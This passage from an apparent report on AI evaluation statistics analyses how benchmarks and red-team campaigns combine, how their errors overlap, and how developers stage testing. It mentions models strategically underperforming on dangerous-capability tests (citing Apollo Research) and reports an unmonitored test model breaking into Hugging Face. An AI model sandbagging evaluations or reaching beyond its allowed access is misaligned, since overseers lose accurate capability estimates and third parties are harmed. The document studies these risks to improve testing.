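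The design also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. This is doubtful for AI models, because whatever makes one population more hazardous will often affect the tests too. If the populations are last year's models and this year's, the harmless models in the newer group will probably be closer to the threshold, so more of them will pass the benchmark and its specificity will be lower. Comparing open-weight with closed models has a similar problem if the red team can retrain only the open ones.

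Latent-class estimation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, and the table may not show when this assumption fails. Suppose that three of the ten hazardous models hide their ability so well that the two tests cannot distinguish them from harmless ones. Latent-class estimation would then give a count of seven hazardous models and sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70. With the three hidden models included, the true sensitivities would be 0.75 and about 0.51. Testing a second population would not reveal the error if some of its models hid their ability in the same way.

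With three tests, a single population is enough, since there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns. The third test could be an uplift trial or a second kind of red team. The simplest version still assumes that all three tests err independently, so the estimates may again be wrong if two of them share a weakness. The method also identifies only a group of models that tend to pass the same tests. Evaluators need other evidence that these models are hazardous and not, for example, just good at answering biology questions.

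### Verification bias

Developers can introduce another error, called verification bias, through their choice of which models to examine closely. Suppose a developer red-teams only the models that the benchmark flags, and treats a red-team success as confirmation that a model is hazardous. In the illustrative population, the benchmark flags 45 models and the red team then confirms about 8. The benchmark had flagged every confirmed hazard, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent. It actually missed one hazardous model, which the red team never examined.

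The same records make the benchmark's specificity look far lower than it is. The benchmark had flagged every model that the red team examined and cleared, so it seems to have been wrong about all of them. The calculation omits the 54 harmless models that the benchmark correctly cleared.

Uplift trials can have this bias too. Hong and colleagues chose their AI models partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, on which leading models already outscored experts. That was sensible for a trial meant to detect danger, but the results leave open whether a model with a low benchmark score might also help a novice. An equation for predicting uplift would have the same limitation if researchers fitted it only to trials of high-scoring models.

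The remedy is to examine a random sample of the cleared models as well and scale up the result. If the developer examines 11 of the 55 models that the benchmark cleared, it counts each hazardous model it finds as five. Over many screens, this gives the correct number of missed hazards on average, but the estimate from a single screen can be far off, even if the follow-up test makes no errors. Because only one of the 55 is hazardous, the sample will exclude it four times out of five, and the benchmark's sensitivity will again appear to be 100 per cent. One time in five the sample will include it, and the developer will estimate that the benchmark missed five hazardous models and caught nine, a sensitivity of 64 per cent. The true figure is 90 per cent. To estimate it reliably in a population this small, the developer would have to examine nearly every model that the benchmark cleared.

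## Flagging on either result or on both, and the effect of shared errors

A developer that has estimates of both tests' error rates can work out how a combined rule would perform. Two simple rules are to flag a model if at least one test is positive (the either rule) or only if both are (the both rule). The either rule catches more hazardous models than the both rule but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. The size of these differences depends on whether the tests err on the same models.

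### The two rules when errors are independent

Suppose that the errors are independent among models of the same true status. If the benchmark misses a hazardous model, the red team is then no more likely than usual to miss it too. The either rule misses a hazardous model only if both tests miss it, so its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.97.

A rule that flags a model on either result clears a harmless model only if both tests clear it, so its specificity is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. A rule that requires both results catches a hazardous model only if both tests flag it, so its sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. It flags a harmless model only if both tests do, so its specificity is 1 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.98.

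| Illustrative results for 100 models | Hazardous models caught (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are correct | Share of cleared models that are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 9 | 36 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Red team alone | 7 | 4.5 | 61% | 3.4% |
| Either rule | 9.7 | 38.7 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Both rule | 6.3 | 1.8 | 78% | 4.0% |

The tests give different results for 40 of the 100 models, and only 3.4 of those are hazardous on average. The either rule flags all 40 and the both rule clears them all, so the choice between the rules depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

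### Adding a test or moving the pass mark

A developer could also catch more hazardous models by lowering the benchmark's pass mark, without running a red team. In the invented figures given earlier, cutting the mark from 60 to 50 per cent catches all 10 hazardous models but flags 60 harmless ones. If the developer applied the lower mark to a random 70 per cent of models and kept the 60 per cent mark for the rest, it would catch 9.7 hazardous models on average, the same as flagging on either result. But it would flag 52.8 harmless models, compared with 38.7 when flagging on either result, so adding the red team is the better way to reach that sensitivity.

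The red team helps even more if the developer also raises the benchmark's mark. At 70 per cent, the benchmark has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. Under the either rule, this stricter benchmark and the red team together catch 9.1 hazardous models and flag 21.6 harmless ones. The benchmark alone, at its usual mark, catches almost as many hazardous models (9) but flags 36 harmless ones.

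This gain depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. If the stricter benchmark and the red team missed the same three hazardous models, the two together would catch only seven.

### When both tests miss the same models

Conditional dependence is the tendency of two tests to err on the same models, among models of the same true status. Covariance measures it. For hazardous models, the covariance c is the share that both tests flag, minus the share that both would flag if their errors were independent:

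c = P(both flag a hazardous model) − 0.90 × 0.70.

If each test's sensitivity stays the same, the either rule's sensitivity becomes 0.97 − c and the both rule's becomes 0.63 + c. The both rule cannot flag more hazardous models than the red team alone, which flags 70 per cent of them, so c can be at most 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07.

| Of 10 hazardous models | Independent errors | Maximum covariance |
|---|---|---|
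| Both tests flag | 6.3 | 7 |
| Only the benchmark flags | 2.7 | 2 |
| Only the red team flags | 0.7 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 0.3 | 1 |

At the maximum, the red team catches nothing that the benchmark missed, and the either rule's sensitivity falls to 0.90, the same as the benchmark's. If the tests' false flags are still independent, the either rule is worse than the benchmark alone, because the red team adds 2.7 false flags and no correct ones.

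The two tests can also wrongly flag the same harmless models. The covariance for harmless models can be at most 0.03. At that value, the either rule's specificity would rise from 0.57 to 0.60 and the both rule's would fall from 0.98 to 0.95. With both covariances at their maximum, the second test would add nothing to the results, because the either rule would flag exactly the models that the benchmark flags and the both rule would flag exactly those that the red team flags.

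A correlation coefficient can make the overlap look smaller than it is. Two tests with different sensitivities cannot be perfectly correlated, and for this pair the highest possible correlation among hazardous models is 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore mean that the red team caught almost no hazardous models that the benchmark had missed.

Covariance can also be negative, if each test tends to catch hazardous models that the other misses. At the minimum of −0.03, the either rule catches all ten hazardous models. A developer can aim for negative covariance by asking the red team to focus on what the benchmark leaves out, such as the virology that SecureBio excluded from the VCT.

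Measuring the covariance takes many models whose status is known. Among ten hazardous models, the expected number that only the red team catches differs by 0.7 between independent errors and maximum overlap. Even if errors are independent, a developer testing ten hazardous models could easily find none that only the red team caught. The chance of finding none drops below 5 per cent only with at least 42 known hazardous models.

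### What makes tests err together

Tests built from the same threat scenario share its gaps. If a developer considers only viruses, neither its virology benchmark nor its red team of biologists will detect that a model can help with a radiological attack. Amazon's trial found material help only in the radiological domain.

If the benchmark and the red team use the same setup, weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to bring out what a model can do, can undermine both tests. Both will miss the same capability if the version of the model they test refuses, has a silent filter or lacks software tools.

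A shared grader can cause both misses and false flags. If one language model grades both the benchmark's written answers and the red team's transcripts, it may mistake a harmless model's confident nonsense for correct information both times. Using a different grader for each test helps only if the graders make different mistakes, and the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not always do so.

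A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back on both tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) cites tests by Apollo Research in which leading models strategically underperformed on dangerous capability evaluations.

A few models of this kind can produce a large covariance. In the earlier example, three of the ten hazardous models hid their ability from both tests, which cut the sensitivities to 0.75 and about 0.51. A developer who multiplied the miss rates would expect the either rule to catch 8.8 of the ten. It would catch 8.1, because those three models account for most of the misses on both tests. The covariance is 0.068, even though the tests err independently within the group of three and within the other seven.

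Switching from fixed questions to open conversation does not remove any of these causes. A second test is more likely to catch something the first test missed if it starts from a different scenario and uses different testers, tools and graders.

### A three-test battery in toxicology

Nobody appears to have published figures on how much misuse tests overlap, but toxicologists have studied a similar problem for decades. They use quick laboratory tests for damage to genes or chromosomes to predict whether a chemical causes cancer, then check the predictions against two-year rodent studies. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) reports such a comparison for four tests and 73 chemicals. The tests did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the rodent results, so none was an obvious choice to rely on alone.

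Regulators came to use a battery of three tests: the Ames test for mutations in bacteria, one for chromosome damage in mammalian cells, and one for gene mutations in mammalian cells. A positive result on any of them often led to animal studies, so the battery worked as an either rule.

Kirkland and colleagues assessed this battery in 2005 on more than 700 chemicals. The Ames test alone detects roughly 60 per cent of rodent carcinogens. The battery detected 93 per cent, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of tests for drug-induced liver damage. But about 80 per cent of the 177 non-carcinogens also tested positive at least once, so the battery's specificity was only about 0.20.

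A battery can become this indiscriminate even if each of its tests correctly clears most harmless chemicals. Three independent tests with a specificity of 0.58 each would together have a specificity of 0.20. A flag from the battery had a likelihood ratio of 0.93 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so it barely changed the odds that a chemical caused cancer. A clean result was more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.07 ÷ 0.20, or 0.35, close to that of a failed campaign by the illustrative red team.

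Later analyses suggest that the third test mostly repeated what the other two had found. Kirkland (2025), in *The core in vitro test battery*, describes 557 rodent carcinogens with laboratory data. The third test, which looks for gene mutations in mammalian cells, detected only 11 (2 per cent) that the other two had missed. All 11 were questionable cases or had no laboratory data on chromosome damage. The third test might have looked quite sensitive if assessed alone, but its value to the battery depended on the carcinogens that only it detected.

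Its false alarms seem to overlap less. Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites*, collected data on 18 agricultural chemicals and related materials. Fifteen were positive on the third test and negative on the Ames test, and every animal study done to follow up a positive laboratory result was negative. This resembles the worst case for the either rule, in which a new test adds false flags but hardly any correct ones. But this sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because Fowler and colleagues had asked companies for materials with positive or equivocal results on the third test. The researchers also work for agrochemical companies and consultancies, which have an interest in less testing.

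Many regulators have since dropped the third test. According to *Genotoxicity Testing Strategy* (Crebelli, 2025), the European Food Safety Authority still flags a substance that tests positive on either of the other two, and an animal study follows. Toxicologists have also tried to reduce false positives in the tests themselves. After a 2006 workshop on the problem, experts recommended lower maximum doses and cells that can repair their DNA normally.

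The toxicologists' reference standard is imperfect too. Many carcinogens cause cancer by means other than DNA damage, so even a perfect set of these tests would miss some of them. Still, the comparison uses hundreds of chemicals with rodent results, far more known cases than evaluators of AI models have.

### Tests at many levels of danger

The either rule also works for a series of tests at different levels of danger. Bova and colleagues model tests ordered by severity and estimate an AI model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. One positive result at or above the danger threshold is therefore enough to flag the model.

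Suppose that a model's true level of danger is y and the threshold is y*. Bova and colleagues assume that the model always fails tests for levels above y, so only tests between y* and y can flag it. They describe how good the tests are at each level u by a detection rate r(u), the chance of detection per unit of danger over a very small step. The probability that every test misses the model is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

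This formula multiplies the miss rates of many small tests, just as the either rule multiplies the example pair's miss rates of 0.10 and 0.30. If the detection rate is constant, the integral is that rate times the distance above the threshold.

On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, a set of tests with a detection rate of 0.5 misses a model at level 6 with probability exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, and a model at level 10 with probability exp(−2.5), or 8 per cent. Models just over the threshold are the easiest to miss because few tests apply to them. Quadrupling the detection rate to 2 cuts these probabilities to 14 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent.

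Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for the higher levels, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The better set of tests now has a probability of exp(−2 − 0.4), or 9 per cent, of missing a model at level 10, and the weaker set has a probability of 41 per cent. If the threshold is well above level 6, both sets will usually miss the model. At a threshold of 8, for example, either set has an 82 per cent chance of missing a level 10 model.

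The derivation assumes that failing the harder tests gives no information about whether the model will pass the easier ones. This would be wrong if one cause, such as refusals, made the model fail them all. If one model in ten recognised every test and held back, then without the drop in testing, the better set would miss 10 per cent of models at level 10 instead of about 1 in 22,000. More tests of the same kind would not help.

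Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false positives, so in their model an extra test can only help. They acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice and that evaluators would struggle to estimate detection rates for real tests. The formula is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a set of tests than for predicting how often the set will miss a hazardous model.

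### Many tests in one release gate

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) covers both false flags and shared errors. It considers a developer choosing among many candidate models, most of which do not meet the standard for release. A gate clears a candidate that passes at least r of k tests, and a failed test counts as a positive result. With two tests, requiring two passes is the either rule, because one failure is enough to flag the candidate, and requiring one pass is the both rule, because flagging then takes two failures.

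Pollanen defines "sensitivity" as the share of acceptable candidates that the gate keeps, which corresponds to specificity in the rest of this discussion. Pollanen's "precision" is the share of cleared candidates that are acceptable, not the share of flags that are correct.

In Pollanen's main example, each test passes 30 per cent of unacceptable candidates and fails 5 per cent of acceptable ones, the same error rates as the illustrative red team. There are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, and the developer wants 99 per cent of cleared candidates to be acceptable. If the tests are independent and a candidate must pass all of them, eight tests are enough. The probability of passing all eight is 0.30^8, or about 1 in 15,000, for an unacceptable candidate and 0.95^8, or 66 per cent, for an acceptable one. Out of 1,000 unacceptable and 10 acceptable candidates, the gate would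 clear an average of 0.07 unacceptable and 6.6 acceptable ones.

To model shared errors, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test:

score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

The candidate passes if its score is above a cutoff, which is set separately for acceptable and unacceptable candidates to give the correct error rates. A candidate's θ is the same on every test, while ε varies from test to test. For an unacceptable candidate, θ represents how hard its flaw is to detect across the whole set of tests. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the score is shared across tests. It is not the correlation between benchmark percentages, and it is generally higher than the correlation between pass/fail results.

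If ρ is 0.5, about 3 per cent of unacceptable candidates pass all eight tests, compared with 1 in 15,000 when the tests are independent. The developer can make up for this by adding tests, but every extra test is another chance to reject an acceptable candidate:

| Latent correlation | Tests needed for the 99 per cent target | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
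| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

A gate that tolerates some failures can do much better, but only if the tests are close to independent. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the target and keeps nearly all acceptable candidates. At a latent correlation of 0.1, requiring 34 passes out of 40 keeps 97 per cent of them. At 0.3, even a gate with 80 tests must require a pass on every test to meet the target, and it then keeps only 28 per cent. Pollanen recommends choosing the most lenient gate that meets the target, because within the model a stricter gate always makes cleared candidates more reliable, no matter how many acceptable ones it rejects.

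The numbers of tests are very large partly because acceptable candidates are so rare in this example. In the illustrative population, by contrast, nine models in ten are harmless. By Pollanen's formula, meeting the 99 per cent target there would take three independent tests of the same kind, or four at a latent correlation of 0.5, and either set would keep about 86 per cent of harmless models. Shared errors therefore make little difference if the developer can accept one hazardous model in every hundred it clears. If it can accept only one in 10,000, it would need seven independent tests, or more than 270 at a correlation of 0.5.

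Underestimating the correlation can also lead a developer to release many more unacceptable candidates. Pollanen describes a developer with 500 candidates, 10 of them acceptable, and 12 tests that each candidate must pass. If the latent correlation is 0.2, as the developer assumes, 94 per cent of cleared candidates are acceptable. If it is 0.4, only 62 per cent are, and the expected number of unacceptable candidates released rises from 0.4 to 4.3.

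These results are calculated from assumed values, not measured from real release decisions. The main model assumes that all tests have the same error rates, that a single hidden factor links them, and that the correlation is the same for acceptable and unacceptable candidates. Real tests might fall into groups. For example, errors might be strongly correlated among three virology benchmarks but only weakly correlated between those benchmarks and a cyber red team.

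Dependence between the tests can even be useful. Pollanen gives an example in which each test alone is no better than a coin flip, but the two always agree on one class of candidate and always disagree on the other. A developer could then classify every candidate correctly by checking whether the results match.

### Certifying a gate from known cases

Pollanen also offers a way to check a gate without assuming anything about how the tests overlap. The developer first fixes the tests, their pass marks and a shortlist of gates. It then runs every gate on candidates that it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable. For each gate, it calculates a lower confidence bound L on the share of acceptable candidates kept and an upper confidence bound U on the share of unacceptable ones cleared. If there are Ω unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, the share of cleared candidates that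 are acceptable is at least

L ÷ (L + Ω × U).

The gate that looks best on a shortlist may do so only by chance. Pollanen therefore makes each bound stricter as the shortlist grows, so that all the bounds hold at once with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The developer can then pick the most lenient gate whose guaranteed figure meets the target. The guarantee covers cleared candidates as a group, but not a single winner that the developer later picks from among them, for instance because it scored best on another test.

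The method needs a lot of data. In the example with 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one, suppose the shortlist has 20 gates and the developer has already shown that one of them keeps at least 30 per cent of acceptable candidates. Certifying that gate would take about 221,000 known unacceptable candidates, and it would have to reject all of them. Published benchmark scores cannot replace these known cases, because capable models tend to do well on many benchmarks at once. Scores from a mixture of models can therefore be highly correlated even if the tests do not err together.

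The illustrative population would need far fewer. Suppose the shortlist contains only the either rule and the both rule, and the developer has already shown that the either rule clears at least half of harmless models. To certify the either rule for the 99 per cent target, the developer would need 95 models known to be hazardous, and the rule would have to flag them all. Even with its full sensitivity of 0.97, the rule would do this only about 6 per cent of the time, so in practice the developer would need a larger sample that allowed for a few misses. Copies of one positive control would not count towards that number because they are not independent cases.

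## Testing in stages

A red-team campaign usually costs far more than a benchmark run, so many developers run the benchmark first and use the result to choose which models to red-team. In the illustrative population, the benchmark sorts the 100 models into 45 high scorers, which it would flag, and 55 low scorers, which it would clear. The developer can then red-team only one of the two groups.

### Which group to red-team

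Suppose the developer clears every low scorer, red-teams the 45 high scorers, and flags those the red team succeeds against. This is the both rule, because the developer flags a model only if it tests positive on both tests. It catches 6.3 of the 10 hazardous models (a sensitivity of 0.63) and flags 1.8 harmless ones. Red-teaming the other 55 models too would give the same results, because the both rule clears low scorers whatever the red team finds.

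A developer can apply the either rule by red-teaming only the low scorers. It flags every high scorer without a campaign, along with any low scorer against which the red team succeeds. This takes 55 campaigns and flags 9.7 hazardous models (a sensitivity of 0.97) and 38.7 harmless ones.

Both savings hold even if the two tests err on the same models, as long as the red-team campaigns stay the same. But the campaigns could change, because testers who know they see only high-scoring models may expect to find something and more readily count a borderline answer as a finding. The developer can limit this bias by withholding the scores and including a few low-scoring models.

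The developer could also apply the both rule in the opposite order, running 100 campaigns and then running the benchmark on the 11.5 models that the red team flags. The decisions would be the same, but starting with the benchmark is cheaper as long as one benchmark run costs less than about 62 per cent of a campaign. A set of questions easily meets that condition, though a benchmark of long agent tasks might not.

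### The limit set by the benchmark

If the developer red-teams only high scorers, the sensitivity of the whole process is

benchmark sensitivity × share of hazardous high scorers that the red team catches.

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect red team could not raise the total above the benchmark's 0.90. Red-teaming only low scorers similarly limits specificity to at most 0.60, because the red team never tests the 36 harmless high scorers and so cannot clear them.

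The limit can be much lower than 0.90. If refusals cut the benchmark's sensitivity to 0.50, the process catches only 3.5 hazardous models, half as many as the red team would have caught by testing every model. A sound benchmark can also cover the wrong harm. For example, a low virology score could keep a model that helps with radiological attacks from reaching the red team.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 with monitoring rather than red-teaming. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. The underestimate therefore led OpenAI to skip the check that might have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's new monitoring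 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. It is mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, so whether a training run must be monitored still depends on an estimate of the model's capability.

### Using the saved campaigns

Red-teaming only the 45 high scorers once each takes 55 fewer campaigns than red-teaming every model. The developer could use 45 of those campaigns to test each high scorer a second time, flagging a model if either campaign succeeds.

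If the campaigns err independently, both miss a hazardous model with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The pair catches 91 per cent of the hazardous high scorers, so the overall sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.82. At least one campaign wrongly flags a harmless high scorer with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Since 40 per cent of harmless models are high scorers, the overall false-flag rate is 0.40 × 0.0975 = 0.039, which gives a specificity of 0.96.

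Red-teaming all 100 models once gives a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The staged process is better on both measures and uses 90 campaigns instead of 100, or about 82 if the developer skips the second campaign whenever the first succeeds. The improvement comes from the benchmark, which removes 54 harmless models but also one hazardous one. The red team then tests a group in which one model in five is hazardous, compared with one in ten among the original 100.

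| Illustrative process | Campaigns | Hazardous models caught (of 10) | Harmless models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team every model once | 100 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Red-team high scorers once | 45 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Red-team high scorers, again if the first campaign fails | 82 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Flag high scorers, red-team low scorers | 55 | 9.7 | 38.7 |

This result depends on the second campaign finding hazardous models that the first one missed. The first campaign misses 2.7 of the nine hazardous high scorers on average, and an independent second campaign would catch 1.9 of those. If the second team misses exactly the same models as the first, sensitivity falls back to 0.63, which is worse than the 0.70 from red-teaming every model once. To match 0.70, the second team has to catch only 26 per cent of the hazardous models that the first team missed.

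Moderate dependence between the two campaigns preserves most of the gain from adding the second. Suppose each campaign catches 90 per cent of the easy hazardous models and 50 per cent of the hard ones, and half of the hazardous models are of each kind. A single campaign still has an average sensitivity of 0.70. The second team now catches 57 per cent of what the first team missed, and the overall sensitivity is 0.78.

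Hiring the same team again would probably bring the figure much closer to zero. If biologists ran the first campaign, a second team of biologists with the same brief might mostly repeat their work, while a team of chemists given more rounds and better software could find something new.

Misses shared by the benchmark and the red team matter less in staged testing. If the red team would also have missed the one hazardous model that the benchmark screens out, skipping that model's campaign does not reduce the number caught. One campaign on each high scorer then catches seven hazardous models, as many as red-teaming all 100.

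### A lower mark for the first stage

A developer worried that the benchmark will miss hazardous models can set a more lenient pass mark, which sends more models to the red team. Suppose this gives the benchmark a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.30. These figures are slightly more pessimistic than the earlier ones for a mark of 50 per cent, at which the benchmark missed nothing. The developer would red-team 9.9 hazardous models and 63 harmless ones, about 73 in total. One campaign on each would catch 6.9 hazardous models, for an overall sensitivity of 0.69, and flag about 3.2 harmless ones. Red-teaming every model would catch only slightly more hazardous ones and would take 27 more campaigns.

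Repeat campaigns are nonetheless a better use of the money in this example. Compared with running one campaign on each of the 45 high scorers, using the lenient mark takes 28 more campaigns and catches 0.63 more hazardous models, or one for every 44 extra campaigns. Repeating failed campaigns on the original 45 catches one more hazardous model for every 20 extra campaigns. Lowering the mark is better only if the second team would catch less than about 31 per cent of the hazardous models the first team missed.

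That comparison assumes the benchmark's sensitivity is 0.90. If it is really 0.50, repeating red-team campaigns cannot catch the five hazardous models that never reached the red team, but lowering the mark might catch some of them. A developer that trusts its benchmark should therefore repeat campaigns, while one that doubts it should lower the mark so that more models reach the red team.

A developer can set a lenient mark by allowing for uncertainty in the score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift, rather than only the average, falls below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the paper recommends collecting a larger sample. A developer could treat benchmark scores the same way. On a 322-question benchmark, a score of 28 per cent has a 95 per cent interval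 from about 23 to 33 per cent. If the mark for red-teaming were 31 per cent, the developer would clear the model based on its score alone but red-team it based on the upper end of the interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the answers, not for refusals or missing topics.

Developers can also use two marks, clearing models below the lenient mark, flagging those above a strict one, and red-teaming only those in between. The strict mark of 70 per cent from the earlier example flags 7 hazardous and 18 harmless models outright. Another 2.9 hazardous and 45 harmless models score between the two marks. After red-teaming these 48, the developer would have caught 9.0 hazardous models and flagged 20 harmless ones in total. Red-teaming every model below the strict mark would take 75 campaigns and raise those totals to 9.1 and about 22. These figures assume that the red team catches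 hazardous models with middling scores as reliably as it catches others. That may be optimistic, since whatever lowered a model's score could also hamper the testers.

None of these arrangements saves much once a benchmark is saturated, because the developer has to red-team nearly every new model or find a harder benchmark.

### Staged tests in cervical screening

Medical researchers have compared staging with double testing on real cases. Laboratories can check for cervical disease by looking for abnormal cells (cytology, or a Pap test) or by testing for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *Efficacy of HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage and/or Repeat HPV DNA Testing in Primary Cervical Cancer Screening*, Naucler, Ryd and colleagues (2009) worked out what 11 screening strategies would have found, using records from 6,257 Swedish women aged 32 to 38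 who had received both tests.

In the double-testing strategy, every woman had both an HPV test and cytology. Doctors referred women for closer examination if their cells looked abnormal or if they had a lasting infection with the same type of HPV. In the staged strategy, every woman had the HPV test, and only those who tested positive had cytology. Women with HPV but normal cells later had a repeat HPV test.

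| Compared with cytology alone | Both tests for everyone | HPV test first, then cytology and repeat HPV test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe precancer or cancer detected | 35% more | 30% more |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 24% lower | 13% lower |
| Screening tests | More than twice as many | 12% more |

The staged strategy kept most of the extra detection with about half as many tests. The two middle figures could be due to chance, since both confidence intervals are consistent with no change. Taken at face value, the detection and accuracy figures imply that double testing would produce about 78 per cent more referrals than cytology alone, while the staged strategy would produce only about 49 per cent more.

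Two features of the staged strategy account for this. The HPV test is more sensitive, so putting it first sets a high limit on how many cases the strategy can detect. Women who tested positive for HPV but had normal cells also got a further test, much as a developer might order a second campaign after the first one fails. Misses are easier to correct in cervical screening than in the screening of AI models. Precancer usually develops slowly and women return for another test some years later, whereas a developer that clears an open-weight model by mistake has no such second chance.

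### Staged rules for AI developers

Published rules for AI developers differ in what they use as the first stage and in how automatically its result triggers the next. The simplest is the advice in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, drawn from earlier work by Barrett and colleagues, to run a benchmark first and then red-team the models that score high. It does not specify a cutoff score or what to do with models below it. A separate recommendation would set a much lower bar for further testing, since it treats even small gains in capability as a reason to test more broadly or deeply.

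METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It starts with inexpensive benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model needs fuller evaluations if it reaches the threshold on any benchmark or was specially trained on chemical or biological data. The training-data condition catches specialized models that might score poorly on general tests but contain extensive knowledge of pathogens.

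METR's first stage is also an either rule, because one high score is enough to send a model on to the next stage. With the illustrative error rates, three independent benchmarks would send on 99.9 per cent of hazardous models and 78 per cent of harmless ones. Real benchmarks overlap, so both figures would be lower. METR lets developers set the thresholds, but advises setting those for hazardous skills well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On one test of laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent. Under METR's template, a model that stays below every threshold and has had no special training in hazardous skills counts as safe to develop and release with respect to catastrophic risk.

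The fuller evaluations put the burden of proof on the developer. To rule out a dangerous capability, the developer has to find tasks that any model with the capability could do, and show that its own model cannot do them even after a serious effort to get it to, including further training. If the developer cannot rule the capability out, it must add protections or stop. A red-team campaign that failed to elicit the capability would therefore not be enough by itself to clear a model that had reached the second stage.

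The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* also starts with general ability. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and similar skills, which it calls leading indicators. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, in which testers attack it, fine-tune it and give it tools to bring out what it can do. Microsoft does not give a score for this step. Models that don't qualify stay under its ordinary AI governance programme.

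General benchmarks are a rather indirect first stage of testing for misuse risk, as Microsoft partly acknowledges. It considers them the most useful early indicators at present but intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities. To avoid saturation, it chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent. It repeats the first stage several times during development and at least every six months afterwards. Repeating the stage can catch a model that has gained ability from new tools or further training, but is less likely to catch one that the benchmarks were never suited to detect, because the tests stay much the same.

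OpenAI relies more on judgement. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release and gives the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that it needs a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. If a score is high, the group can recommend safeguards without a deep dive. The three options resemble the scheme with two marks, except that people decide case by case which models are in the middle.

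OpenAI also screens releases before the automated tests, applying the framework only to those that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not already address. A model derived from one that fell below the "High" level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score cannot establish that it has. OpenAI therefore also looks for evidence from red teams, experts and outside evaluators. It has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule this out. This precaution differs from the both rule, which clears a high scorer after one failed campaign. If no campaign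 were convincing enough to rule out danger, OpenAI's approach would flag all 45 high scorers in the illustrative population, including 36 harmless models.

| Rule | What leads to deeper testing | Models below that point |
|---|---|---|
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | A benchmark score suggesting high misuse potential | Not specified |
| METR | Any one benchmark mark reached, or special training on chemical or biological data | Treated as safe with respect to catastrophic risk |
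| Microsoft | "Frontier capabilities" on general benchmarks | Stay under the ordinary governance programme |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | The group may recommend no further action |

Some of these rules are becoming outdated. METR's undated draft template uses the leading models of early 2024 as its example of the frontier, so a developer that copied those reference points now would probably send most new models to the second stage. According to Constantin, OpenAI's reason for rewriting its framework was that the document, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version.

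### Checking the models that scored low

None of the stages described in the four rules includes deeper tests on a sample of low-scoring models. OpenAI comes closest, because *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its deep dives as partly a check on the automated tests. Running a deep dive on a low-scoring model would be a good way to check them, but OpenAI does not commit to doing this.

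The illustrative budget has room for a sample of low scorers. Red-teaming the high scorers up to twice takes about 82 campaigns, so the developer could add 11 randomly chosen low scorers and still run fewer than 100. This would probably not catch another hazardous model, because only one of the 55 low scorers is hazardous and there is a 14 per cent chance that the sample includes it and the red team catches it. The 11 campaigns would also produce about 0.5 false flags on average, so the developer would have to confirm any red-team success before acting on it.

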